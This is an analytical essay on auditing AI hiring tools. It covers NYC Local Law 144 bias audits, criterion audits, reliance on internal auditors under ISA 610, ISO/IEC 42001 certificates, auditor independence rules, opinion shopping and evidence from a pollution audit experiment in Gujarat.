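An auditor who verifies indirectly can still reject the vendor's choice of data, demand more documents, interview staff and watch an engineer repeat a calculation. But to ask for a missing test, the auditor must first notice that it is missing. Detailed public criteria help, because both sides can then see which tests the company must run. They help less with harms that the criteria's writers did not foresee. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) makes the related point that conformity assessments under EU law aim at compliance, whereas researchers, journalists and civil society groups set out to uncover harm. It argues that the law should give these outsiders access to data and models as well.

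The argument about critical distance is also weaker than it seems, because an audit firm can restore much of that distance by having one team run the tests and another review them. The company's control over what it tests is harder to fix as long as the auditor does no testing. Lam and colleagues' preference also suits a firm that sells verification audits, although that does not make their argument wrong.

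Indirect verification works best when the measure is settled, the company has a strong internal audit function, and the auditor must cover many similar systems. It also helps when the test data are too sensitive to leave the company. Direct assessment is better when the requirement is vague, an error could do serious harm, or the company has nobody independent of the product team to check its tests, as is likely at a twelve-person start-up, even one with good engineers.

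Most audits could combine the two, and Lam and colleagues allow for this. For the hiring tool, a hybrid might go as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down which groups, measures and data the tests ought to cover.
2. The vendor submits its own tests, and the auditor compares them with that list.
3. The auditor accepts routine results after repeating a sample of them.
4. The auditor runs its own tests where the vendor's are missing or depend heavily on judgement, for instance on fresh applications that the vendor's engineers have never seen.
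5. A colleague who took no part in those tests reviews them.

The order of the first two steps matters because an auditor who reads the vendor's test report first will tend to think about the problem in the vendor's terms. The notified body's procedure under the EU's AI Act is also a hybrid, but it starts with the provider's own tests.

### How financial auditors decide what to rely on

Step 3 raises the question of how much of the compliance staff's work the auditor may accept. IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) sets detailed rules on this for audits of financial statements. It does not bind AI auditors, but most of it carries over easily.

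The external auditor first evaluates whether the internal audit function is objective and competent, and whether it works in a systematic and disciplined way. If it fails on any of these, the external auditor cannot use any of its work. Strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another, so a highly competent evaluation team would still fail if its bonuses depended on the launch date.

In an AI company, the internal auditors' objectivity depends mainly on whom they answer to. The external auditor would find out whether they have direct access to the board, who decides their pay, whether they also build or operate the system, and whether management restricts what they may tell outsiders. The IAASB treats reporting to management as a significant threat to objectivity, which other safeguards may or may not reduce enough.

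The team would need to understand machine learning and statistics as well as auditing. An experienced internal auditor from a bank may know how to test whether staff followed a procedure but not notice that the same CVs appear in both the training and test data. The team also needs enough people and computing power for the number of systems it covers.

The external auditor would look for evidence of a disciplined method, such as written test plans that predate the results, records of failed runs as well as successful ones, and signs that a second person reviewed the work. Unless someone logged every run, a vendor that ran nine bias tests and kept the best one would have much the same file as a vendor that ran a single test and reported the result.

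Even if company staff pass these tests, ISA 610 requires the external auditor to do more of the work directly as the judgement involved and the risk of a serious error increase. In an accounting example from the IAASB, internal auditors may help check how long customers' debts have been overdue, but the external auditor must judge whether the company has set aside enough money for bad debts. Similarly, in the hiring audit, company staff could help count how many men and women the tool recommended, but the external auditor would decide whether "recommended" is the right outcome to measure. The external auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion.

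The auditor must also re-perform some of the internal auditors' work. This can mean examining the same items again or, where that is impossible, similar ones. The IAASB considers re-performance more persuasive than interviews or reading the working papers, and expects auditors to concentrate on the areas that involve the most judgement and risk.

Suppose the vendor's internal auditors checked 4,000 applications and recorded the tool's recommendation for each. If 5 per cent of those records are wrong, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one wrong record about 95 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent are wrong, a sample of that size will contain none of the errors more than half the time. A few errors among 4,000 records may not matter much unless they all affect one small group of applicants, which is a good reason to sample small groups more heavily. Sampling these records cannot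 reveal problems with applicants the vendor did not include.

Under ISA 610, little of an AI company's testing counts as internal audit. If the people doing the checks have operational duties, or their function lacks objectivity or a disciplined method, their checks count as the company's own controls. The external auditor can test whether these controls work but cannot substitute them for audit evidence the way it can with internal audit work. Bias tests by the engineers who built the tool are controls of this kind, as are most reviews by a compliance team that takes part in launch decisions. An auditor using indirect verification should therefore treat the engineers' results as a claim to check. If a separate internal audit team has already checked that claim, the external auditor may have less to do.

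External auditors sometimes also borrow internal auditors as temporary staff, which IAASB calls "direct assistance". The company must agree in writing not to interfere, and the borrowed staff may not make significant judgements or check their own earlier work. Even so, the UK's Financial Reporting Council banned the practice in its own version of the standard, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 610 (Revised June 2013)* (2013). AI auditors who lack technical staff may want to borrow the client's engineers, but even the less strict international standard would bar engineers from checking a system they built.

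### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Many companies will also offer the auditor a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 as internal evidence. This international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its use or development of AI.

To obtain a certificate, a company decides which parts of its business the management system covers. It assesses its AI risks and the possible effects on people, selects controls and explains why it left others out, runs internal audits, and has its senior managers review the results. An outside certification body then examines documents, interviews staff and checks samples of records. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter surveillance audits in between. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certification bodies.

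An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an outsider found a working process for managing AI within the stated scope. An external auditor can therefore expect to find risk assessments, named responsibilities and a record of corrections. The certificate supports the view that the company works in a disciplined way. It is weaker evidence of objectivity, because the standard requires internal audits by impartial auditors but not a board-level function in Schuett's strict sense.

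An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that any particular AI system is safe, accurate or fair. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no limit on differences between groups. A vendor of hiring software could record a gap between men and women in its tool's results, accept it under its own risk criteria and still keep its certificate. The certification body would check that the vendor followed its process, and might never test the tool. Ema and colleagues make the same distinction for recruitment software, treating an audit of the AI system as separate from an audit of the provider's internal controls.

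An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The standard was not harmonised under the Act as of October 2026, so it gave no presumption of conformity, even for the provider's quality management system. A company can reuse many of its certification documents, but it still has to complete the conformity assessment for each high-risk system. A buyer who sees the certificate in a vendor's sales material should read the scope statement first, because the certificate may cover the vendor's customer-service chatbot but not its hiring tool.

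### How the division of work fails

The division of work fails if the auditor helps design the controls it later audits. If a firm writes the vendor's bias-testing procedure in spring and audits the tool in autumn, an honest report on a poor procedure would have to criticise the firm's own advice. Accountants call this a self-review threat. The IAASB gives the example of an external auditor who also provides internal audit services to the client and may then accept the results with too little scepticism. An auditor can avoid the problem by explaining which criterion the vendor failed and why, and letting the vendor choose the fix.

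Internal auditors can also end up reviewing their own work. The IIA has long held that they should not give assurance on activities they run or recently ran, and its 2026 statement calls for safeguards when the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties. In research by the Internal Audit Foundation and Baker Tilly that the IIA cites, 80 per cent of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to internal audit's independence from responsibilities it shared with the second line. They were judging arrangements in their own profession, so an external auditor should assess that independence separately.

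A company can also withhold what its own staff found. For example, the vendor's internal auditors might discover in May that the bias test excluded everyone who applied by phone, and management might later give the external auditor only the final test report. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. An external auditor with formal access can learn more by requesting the internal audit plan and a complete list of reports, looking for gaps, and speaking privately to the head of internal audit. If internal audit also received whistleblowers' concerns, as Schuett proposes, its head would have more to tell the external auditor.

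Full disclosure may lead staff to stop writing critical memos, though, if they expect every one to reach an outsider who publishes reports. It seems better for the auditor to see the internal findings in confidence, publish its own conclusions, and disclose in its report any refusal by the company to give access.

Finally, once an external auditor has approved the hiring tool, managers may treat the report as a replacement for internal testing and cut the internal team to save money. But the auditor relied on that team's records, and without them the next audit will need far more direct testing or will rest on weaker evidence. A vendor that updates its model every month and is audited once a year will also release about eleven versions between audits, and only its own staff can test those versions before applicants encounter them.

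## Turning a legal requirement into audit criteria

Before an auditor can report that a hiring tool complies with a law, someone has to decide what counts as complying. The law seldom settles this. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a test of a tool's "disparate impact", meaning a disproportionate effect on one group, intended or not. The law does not specify which records to use for the test or how many applicants are enough. Audit criteria fill these gaps with conditions that an auditor can check against documents and test results.

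### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues designed the criterion audit to check a system against a law or standard. The system counts as compliant only if it satisfies every criterion, so an excellent result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. Each criterion must also let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence that is realistically available. "The vendor shall disclose the selection rate for each sex" would qualify, but "The tool shall be fair" would not, because two auditors could look at the same results and disagree.

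Lam and colleagues set four conditions for these audits. The criteria must be standardised and public. The audit must aim to measure compliance with the law or standard, or give assurance about it, a narrow aim that makes audits easier to compare. The auditors need standardised training and accreditation, and must follow professional rules on ethics and quality. The auditor must publish at least enough of the results for readers to understand whether the system complies, though the company can keep security details and trade secrets private. AI auditing had no official certification bodies when the paper was written, so auditors could only loosely meet the accreditation condition.

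### Five tests of a good criterion

Accountants have a general method for judging criteria, set out in the IAASB's ISAE 3000. Before accepting the work, a practitioner must decide whether the criteria have five characteristics. The examples below apply these characteristics to a hiring tool.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A criterion that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It helps users make decisions | "The vendor shall publish a statement of its values" |
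| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing likely to affect users' decisions | A set that covers sex but ignores race |
| Reliability | Different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results | "Differences between groups shall be small" |
| Neutrality | It does not bias the result | "The vendor shall report its results for a month of its choice" |
| Understandability | The users can understand the resulting information | A formula that employers cannot interpret, with no explanation |

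These characteristics can conflict. For example, a longer list of criteria may be more complete but harder to understand. The IAASB leaves the balance to professional judgement. Practitioners who discover partway through an audit that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. If they continue, they must qualify their conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give one.

A practitioner may presume that criteria laid down by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. The same presumption covers criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process, if the criteria are relevant to what users need to know. It does not cover criteria that practitioners develop themselves.

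### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion in the city, if the tools "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

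The employer is responsible for these duties, although a vendor may commission an audit that many of its customers use. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

Most of the detail is in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rule covers employers only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit.

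The rule also sets the minimum content of a bias audit. For a tool that selects people, the audit must calculate each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For a tool that only gives scores, the audit instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Both kinds of audit must cover the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Hispanic women, and must state how many people were left out because their sex or race was unknown.

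Local Law 144 does not require a tool to pass its audit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the audit's results. An employer could publish an audit showing that its tool recommended men twice as often as women and still comply with the law. It might, however, face a claim under federal, state or city anti-discrimination laws, which apply regardless of the audit.

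### The disparate impact criteria

Lam and colleagues turned the law into 14 criteria with 38 sub-criteria, working from the legal text and their own experience of testing algorithms for bias. Because they prefer indirect verification, the criteria describe evidence that the company must submit. The eight criteria labelled Q concern the disparate impact analysis, the only analysis the law explicitly requires.

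| Criterion | What the company must show | Relation to the city's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Q.A | Which tool it analysed, and where the tool begins and ends if it has several automated parts | The law defines which tools it covers, but not how to divide them |
| Q.B | Why the data suit the analysis, and that both are recent | The city requires an explanation of the data but sets no limit on their age |
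| Q.C | Which demographic categories the data cover, how it collected them, and which categories it left out | The city requires sex and race or ethnicity, but no list of omissions |
| Q.D | What counts as a positive outcome, and which user settings affect it | The rule defines selection but does not mention settings |
| Q.E | How it calculates the selection or scoring rate | Follows the rule |
| Q.F | Which groups the tool favours and disfavours, including combinations of sex and race | Largely follows the rule |
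| Q.G | The impact ratios with their margins of error, and a justification for any ratio below 0.8 | The rule requires only the ratios |
| Q.H | Whether differences in selection rates are statistically significant, using a specified test | The city has set no specific requirement |

Q.D is probably the most useful addition, because the vendor's choice of which outcome to analyse can determine the result. Suppose recruiters can set the score at which a tool recommends an applicant. The tool might recommend men and women at equal rates with a cut-off of 60 but favour men at 80. Under Q.D, the vendor must disclose the settings it used for the analysis and justify the defaults for those that affect the outcome. The auditor can then ask whether recruiters use the tool with those settings.

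Some other criteria fit the city's requirements less well. Sub-criterion Q.B.4 requires the data to come from within a year of the analysis. That seems to rule out an audit based on three years of records, which the department's own example permits. Q.C.5 allows a company to infer applicants' sex or race (from their names, for instance) if it justifies the method, but the department's published answers forbid inferred data. Lam and colleagues explain that city officials suggested in a question session and later exchanges that inference might be acceptable for test data. Q.C.5 is not limited to test data, however, so an auditor who followed it literally could accept evidence that the city's published guidance prohibits.

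The law may also require the auditor, rather than the company, to do the testing. It defines a bias audit as an independent auditor's evaluation that includes testing the tool, but under indirect verification the company tests the tool and the auditor reviews that testing. The department lets vendors coordinate data collection, but in its answers it describes the calculations as part of the auditor's evaluation. Auditors could remove this doubt by recalculating the ratios from the company's records, which would take little extra work.

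None of the eight criteria limits the size of the gap between groups. The tool in the earlier example recommends 30 per cent of the men and 21 per cent of the women, so its impact ratio for women is 0.7. Q.G therefore requires the vendor to justify the gap, but not to reduce it. If the analysis is sound and the auditor accepts the justification, the tool can satisfy every Q criterion. An employer who reads "passed" on the certificate may conclude that the tool treats men and women alike, when the auditor has established only that the vendor analysed the difference properly.

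### One criterion, from the law to the evidence

Suppose the vendor has few demographic records for past applicants and wants to test its tool on CVs from paid volunteers. The law requires a disparate impact test but does not mention this situation. Section 5-302 of the rule requires historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and permits test data only if the historical data are insufficient for a "statistically significant" audit. The published summary must then explain why the audit did not use historical data and how the test data came about.

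Lam and colleagues put this into sub-criterion Q.B.2, which requires a company that uses test data to justify not using historical data, show that the historical sample is too small, and describe how it collected the test data. The vendor might submit a count of past applicants whose sex and race it knows, a calculation of the smallest gap detectable with that many applicants, and its records of how it recruited the volunteers. A note that reads "insufficient data available" would not be enough. The auditor could verify the count by watching an engineer rerun the database query.

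The auditor still has to judge how small a sample is too small, because the department has not defined a statistically significant audit. Suppose the vendor has usable records for 400 men and 400 women. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the audit needs about 370 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 30 and 21 per cent, and about 490 to have a 90 per cent chance. An auditor who considers 80 per cent adequate would require the vendor to use its real records, while one who insists on 90 per cent would let it use the volunteers, and both would be applying Q.B.2 correctly. The criterion would be more reliable if it stated how large a gap the data must be able to reveal, and with what probability.

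### Going beyond the law

The remaining six criteria have no direct counterpart in Local Law 144, and three of them concern governance. The company must have a party accountable for the risks of disparate impact, preferably a committee (G.A). It must define that party's duties, and the party must have real influence over changes to the product (G.B). It must also show that the party carried out its duties before the audit began (G.C). A committee's charter could satisfy the first two, but for G.C the company would need something like meeting minutes showing that the committee discussed a bias test and acted on it.

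The other three concern risk assessment. The company must have completed an assessment of the tool within the year before the audit report (R.A). The assessment must identify risks of bias at every stage of the tool's life and show awareness of the people affected (R.B). It must also evaluate those risks rigorously, from the viewpoints of several groups inside and outside the company and along more than one dimension, such as likelihood and severity (R.C).

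Lam and colleagues regard these additions as prerequisites for a rigorous disparate impact analysis. In their view, an auditor cannot vouch for the company's figures without knowing who was responsible for them and how the company decided what to measure. They give the example of a tool that shows recruiters candidates in pages. A risk assessment might show that candidates on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. The auditor should then check whether the measure used for the impact ratios reflects this. If the company counts every candidate on the list as "selected", the ratios could look perfect even when most of the women are on the second page.

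*The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site with illustrations from the audit vendor Holistic AI, describes a more troubling case, in which an employer's tool produces unequal recommendations and the employer adjusts applicants' scores by race until the results look balanced. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids such adjustments, but an auditor who examined only the outcomes would find nothing wrong. This is a good argument for examining the process behind the figures, but a weaker one for these particular governance criteria, because a company could have an accountable committee with well-defined duties and still adjust the scores. An auditor would be more likely to discover the adjustments by asking about the tool's parts and settings, under Q.A and Q.D.

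### Is the auditor still measuring compliance?

The main objection to the extra criteria is that an auditor who adds requirements to a law is no longer measuring compliance with it. A ten-person vendor might analyse its tool carefully, with good data and correct ratios, but have nobody formally accountable for bias. An employer could use that analysis in an audit that satisfies the city, but the tool would fail the criterion audit because it must meet every criterion to count as compliant. A reader of the report might then wrongly conclude that the employer was breaking the law.

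The objection seems right about the verdict, even though the extra work may be worthwhile. Lam and colleagues could reply that the law allows a broader audit, since a bias audit "shall include but not be limited to" disparate impact testing and the department describes its requirements as minimums. But this wording only allows the auditor to examine more, and does not oblige a company to have a risk committee.

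The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) advises that when a law is not specific enough to audit against, management should write a "basis of preparation" explaining how it has applied the law and why. The auditor then names both the law and this document as criteria in the opinion. ISAE 3000 similarly requires auditors to warn readers when criteria serve a special purpose. Bias auditors could follow the same principle by giving separate conclusions on the city's minimum requirements and on governance and risk. The small vendor would meet the minimum requirements but fail on governance and risk, and an employer could decide how much that failure mattered.

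The authors' commercial interest is another reason to keep the conclusions separate. Their company, BABL AI, had used the framework to perform bias audits under Local Law 144 since 2022. Extra criteria give the company more work to charge for, but they could also drive away vendors, who can choose an auditor that asks for less. It would therefore be unfair to assume that the criteria are there for profit. Still, readers should know which requirements the city set and which were added by the firm that sells the audit.

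### Vague criteria and checklists

Lam and colleagues warn that if the law is too broad, companies can satisfy the audit criteria without changing anything important, and that if it is too restrictive, the auditor ticks boxes while the harm the law was meant to prevent continues.

ICAEW tests whether a law is too vague by asking if two materially different presentations of the same subject could both count as properly prepared under it. If they could, the law alone is probably too vague to serve as criteria. The "appropriate" level of accuracy in the EU's AI Act would fail this test without a standard to interpret it. Some of Lam and colleagues' criteria might fail it too. R.C.2 requires the company to assess risks in a "sufficiently rigorous manner", and R.B.2 requires "awareness" of the people affected. A careful auditor might demand interviews with rejected applicants, while another might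 accept a paragraph that mentions them. Auditors are therefore most likely to disagree about the extra criteria, which makes it riskier to pass or fail a tool based on them.

Local Law 144 has the opposite problem. It specifies the calculations closely but requires none for age or disability, so an auditor can follow it exactly and never learn that a tool rejects most applicants over 50. Under Q.C, the company must at least tell readers which categories it left out, but this does not protect applicants.

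The scope can also be too narrow within the categories the law covers. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reported on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. This can happen under the city's requirements because an audit may combine data from companies that hire for different positions. A tool could favour white applicants for management jobs and black applicants for warehouse jobs, yet the combined figures might look equal. Separate results for each type of job would reveal the pattern but rely on smaller samples.

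Another weakness of public criteria is that companies can design their evidence around them. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a company could "reverse engineer" their criteria to game the audit, though they saw no immediate cause for concern. Secret criteria would be worse because readers could not tell what a pass meant. Auditors can reduce the risk of gaming by keeping the criteria public but not announcing which records they will sample.

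Criteria can also stop working when they depend on another body's rules. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the workforce report that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) required of employers. In *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, Hsu (2026) reported in December that the commission had voted 2–1 to end this data collection. The city law refers to categories that employers are "required" to report, so it is unclear what an audit must cover once federal law requires none. The city may decide that its categories still apply, but writing them into its own law would be safer. Lam and colleagues' criteria are less dependent on federal reporting rules because Q.C names race or ethnicity and gender directly.

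### Who should write the criteria

In financial auditing, outside bodies write the rules for a company's accounts, not the company or its auditor. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issues the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which many companies follow when preparing their accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues standards for how auditors examine those accounts. AI auditing had no widely adopted equivalent of either set of standards when Lam and colleagues wrote, so they wrote the criteria themselves and then audited against them.

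Auditors are in some respects well placed to draft criteria, because they know which records companies keep and which requirements sound clear but are impossible to check. Lam and colleagues urge regulators to learn from that experience, and a legislator could easily miss a detail like the gap between 370 and 490 applicants. But audit firms also have a financial interest in what the criteria say, because long criteria bring in fees and easy ones attract clients.

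Letting the audited company set the criteria is worse. The company knows its system best, but it can choose an interpretation of the law that the system already meets. ICAEW's basis of preparation has this weakness because management writes it. The auditor must then test whether the document is neutral and complete, and be confident enough to reject it if it isn't.

Independent bodies such as ForHumanity, whose *NYC Bias Audit* is a separate certification scheme for the same law, avoid some of these conflicts. But the audited company still chooses which systems the auditor will examine, and their contract records the choice. A vendor could submit its CV screener and leave out its video interview tool, so the certificate needs to name the system clearly. The field is also small. Shea Brown, one of Lam's co-authors, helped write a ForHumanity report on the city's bias audits in 2021. Lam and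 colleagues worry that companies may steer the writing of standards toward their own interests, and an independent body can face that pressure too if most of its experts come from the industry.

A public regulator is the best candidate to set the minimum requirements, because it can consult openly and its criteria apply to everyone. New York's department published two drafts of its rule and took comments from employers, vendors, law firms and advocacy groups. After the second round, it tightened the rule by adding a duty to report how many people of unknown sex or race the audit left out, but loosened it by letting auditors omit impact ratios for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the department's example, Native Americans are 41 of about 2,600 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio. The summary would still have to justify the omission and give their numbers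 and selection rate.

Regulators are slower than audit firms and may lack technical staff, so they will need auditors' advice. If New York's department concluded that a bias analysis is unreliable without an accountable committee and a risk assessment, it could propose amending its rule to require both. The law's open-ended definition of a bias audit gives the department some room to do this. If the amendments were adopted, auditors who checked for the committee and the risk assessment would be measuring compliance.

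## Choosing an auditor who is independent

Clear criteria are of little use if the auditor who applies them wants the company to pass. Accountants therefore expect auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence influences the conclusion, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would have no cause to doubt this. Nobody can observe an auditor's motives, so most rules deal with things an outsider can check, such as contracts, shareholdings and jobs.

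### What can compromise an auditor

The most obvious threat to an auditor's independence is the fee. If a vendor of hiring software pays a firm $40,000 a year for a bias audit, an unfavorable report may cost the firm next year's fee and the business of other vendors who hear about it.

Other services that an auditor sells to the vendor can threaten its independence more than the audit fee does. If the firm also earns $300,000 a year advising the vendor on AI governance, an unfavorable audit could lose it far more than the fee. Lam and colleagues disclose that they work as consultants as well as auditors. They may not do both for the same client, but their disclosure shows how easily this conflict of interest can arise in a young industry.

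An auditor who has worked on the system faces the self-review threat described earlier, because they would have to criticise their own choices. Staff who move between the vendor and the audit firm cause a similar problem. A former engineer of the vendor may trust old colleagues' explanations too readily, and an auditor who hopes to join the vendor may avoid upsetting a future employer.

Shared investors are harder to detect than a stake that one company holds in the other. A venture fund that owns part of both the vendor and the audit firm gains when the vendor's product sells, and it may have a say in who runs the audit firm.

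### What the rules require

| Threat | Local Law 144 (bias auditors) | Digital Services Act, Article 37 (platform auditors) | AI Act, Article 31 (notified bodies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the company | No specific rule | Allowed, unless it depends on the result | Allowed |
| Other services | No specific rule, unless they involve the tool | None related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after | No consultancy that conflicts with independent judgement |
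| Prior work on the system | Disqualifies the auditor permanently | Disqualifies the auditor for 12 months | No direct involvement in designing, developing or marketing high-risk systems |
| Staff moving between the two | No employment relationship during the audit | No specific rule | No specific waiting period |
| Shared investors | No direct or material indirect financial interest during the audit | General ban on conflicts of interest, including with connected companies | Independence from the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system |
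| Long relationship | No limit | Ten consecutive years | No limit |

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" but does not define independence. A rule from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines an independent auditor as one "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" and lists three disqualifications. Two of them, on employment and financial interests, apply only during the audit. An engineer who never worked on the tool could therefore leave the vendor a few days before auditing it, and an auditor could join the vendor a few days after finishing.

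The city's rule does not mention the audit fee. A broad reading of "direct financial interest" would include the fee, but would also disqualify every auditor whom a vendor or employer pays. The ban on financial interests also does not clearly cover an investor that the auditor shares with the vendor or employer, because it concerns only what the auditor owns.

The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about non-audit services. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) lists training, software maintenance, advice on internal controls and one-off tests of content moderation among these services. Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. Firms that share an audit may pool their expertise, but each firm and subcontractor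 must itself be independent.

The platform must check an auditor's independence before choosing it, even though the platform has the most to gain from a lenient auditor. The European Commission partly makes up for this by requiring the audit report to include the contracts between the platform and the auditor, so regulators can examine the terms later. Firms that audit the platform's accounts remain eligible. For a very large company, that work could easily be worth more than the platform audit, so the ban on non-audit services may not cover the auditor's largest source of income from the client.

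Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and also places limits on their managers and assessors. Lam and colleagues, citing the Commission's 2021 proposal, wrote that the Act offers no guidelines on independence, which is wrong about the Act as adopted. But the Article 31 rules cover only notified bodies, not an auditor whom a hiring vendor engages voluntarily, so the criticism is still close to the truth for most stand-alone high-risk systems.

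Lam and colleagues' definition of independence allows a company to pay its auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. This is realistic about how auditors earn a living, but the definition depends almost entirely on what counts as "rigorous", which they do not define. They suggest possible safeguards, including having the government select auditors, but acknowledge that little stops auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible. For now, paid auditors mostly have to impose the safeguards on themselves.

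### Opinion shopping

Companies can look for the auditor most likely to give a favourable conclusion, a practice called opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues warn that auditors who impose strict independence safeguards on themselves can lose business as a result, and that bias auditors in New York have an incentive to meet only the legal minimum.

Shopping for an auditor can do a lot of damage even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor wrongly passes a deficient system 20 per cent of the time. If a company tries three auditors, the chance that all three reject the system is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The company therefore has about a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one pass, which it can publish.

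An example of 1,000 systems, of which 700 comply, illustrates how this affects the value of a pass. Each auditor passes 95 per cent of the compliant systems.

| | Compliant systems that pass | Deficient systems that pass | Probability that a pass means compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 665 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 92% |
| Best of three audits | About 700 of 700 | 146 of 300 | 83% |

Here, second opinions reverse the first auditor's mistaken rejections of 35 compliant systems, but they also let through 86 additional deficient ones.

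The calculation assumes that the auditors err independently. Real auditors often share training, methods and criteria, so they may well notice and miss the same faults. If all three always agreed, the company would gain nothing by trying more than one, and the false-pass rate would stay at 20 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that companies choose auditors at random, but they would look for a lenient one. If one auditor passes 60 per cent of deficient systems and 95 per cent of compliant ones, and every company hires that auditor, only 79 per cent of the systems that pass are compliant. That is worse than the best-of-three result, even though no company has hidden a failed audit.

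Companies can shop for an auditor who accepts flattering data or a convenient definition of "selected", even though New York City's bias audits have no pass or fail result. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires employers to publish a summary of only their most recent audit, so an employer could commission audits until the figures look good and publish only the last one.

### An experiment on who chooses and pays

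The strongest experimental evidence about auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons a year and reports to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports.

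Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the ordinary system, and the others had four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
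2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

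Plants in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of a proper one, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Rechecks near the end of the experiment showed that auditors in this system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the rechecks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

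The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme.

The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the ordinary system. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures tentative.

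The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the staff who did the rechecks might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

### What carries over to AI

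AI auditors face the same problem, because the company they audit usually chooses them, pays them and can replace them the next year. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits, although they caution that their results may not apply elsewhere. Their experiment also suggests that certifying and rotating auditors is not enough, since Gujarat did both and still received unreliable reports.

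Rechecks would suit some parts of an AI audit well. A second auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same records and should get the same answer, whereas a factory's emissions may change between visits. But many disputes in AI audits are about matters of judgement, such as whether a risk assessment was rigorous enough. Honest auditors may disagree about these, so a bonus for matching the rechecker would mostly reward auditors for conforming.

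Credit ratings also depend on judgement, and research suggests that who pays for them may affect them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but credit rating is closer to AI auditing.

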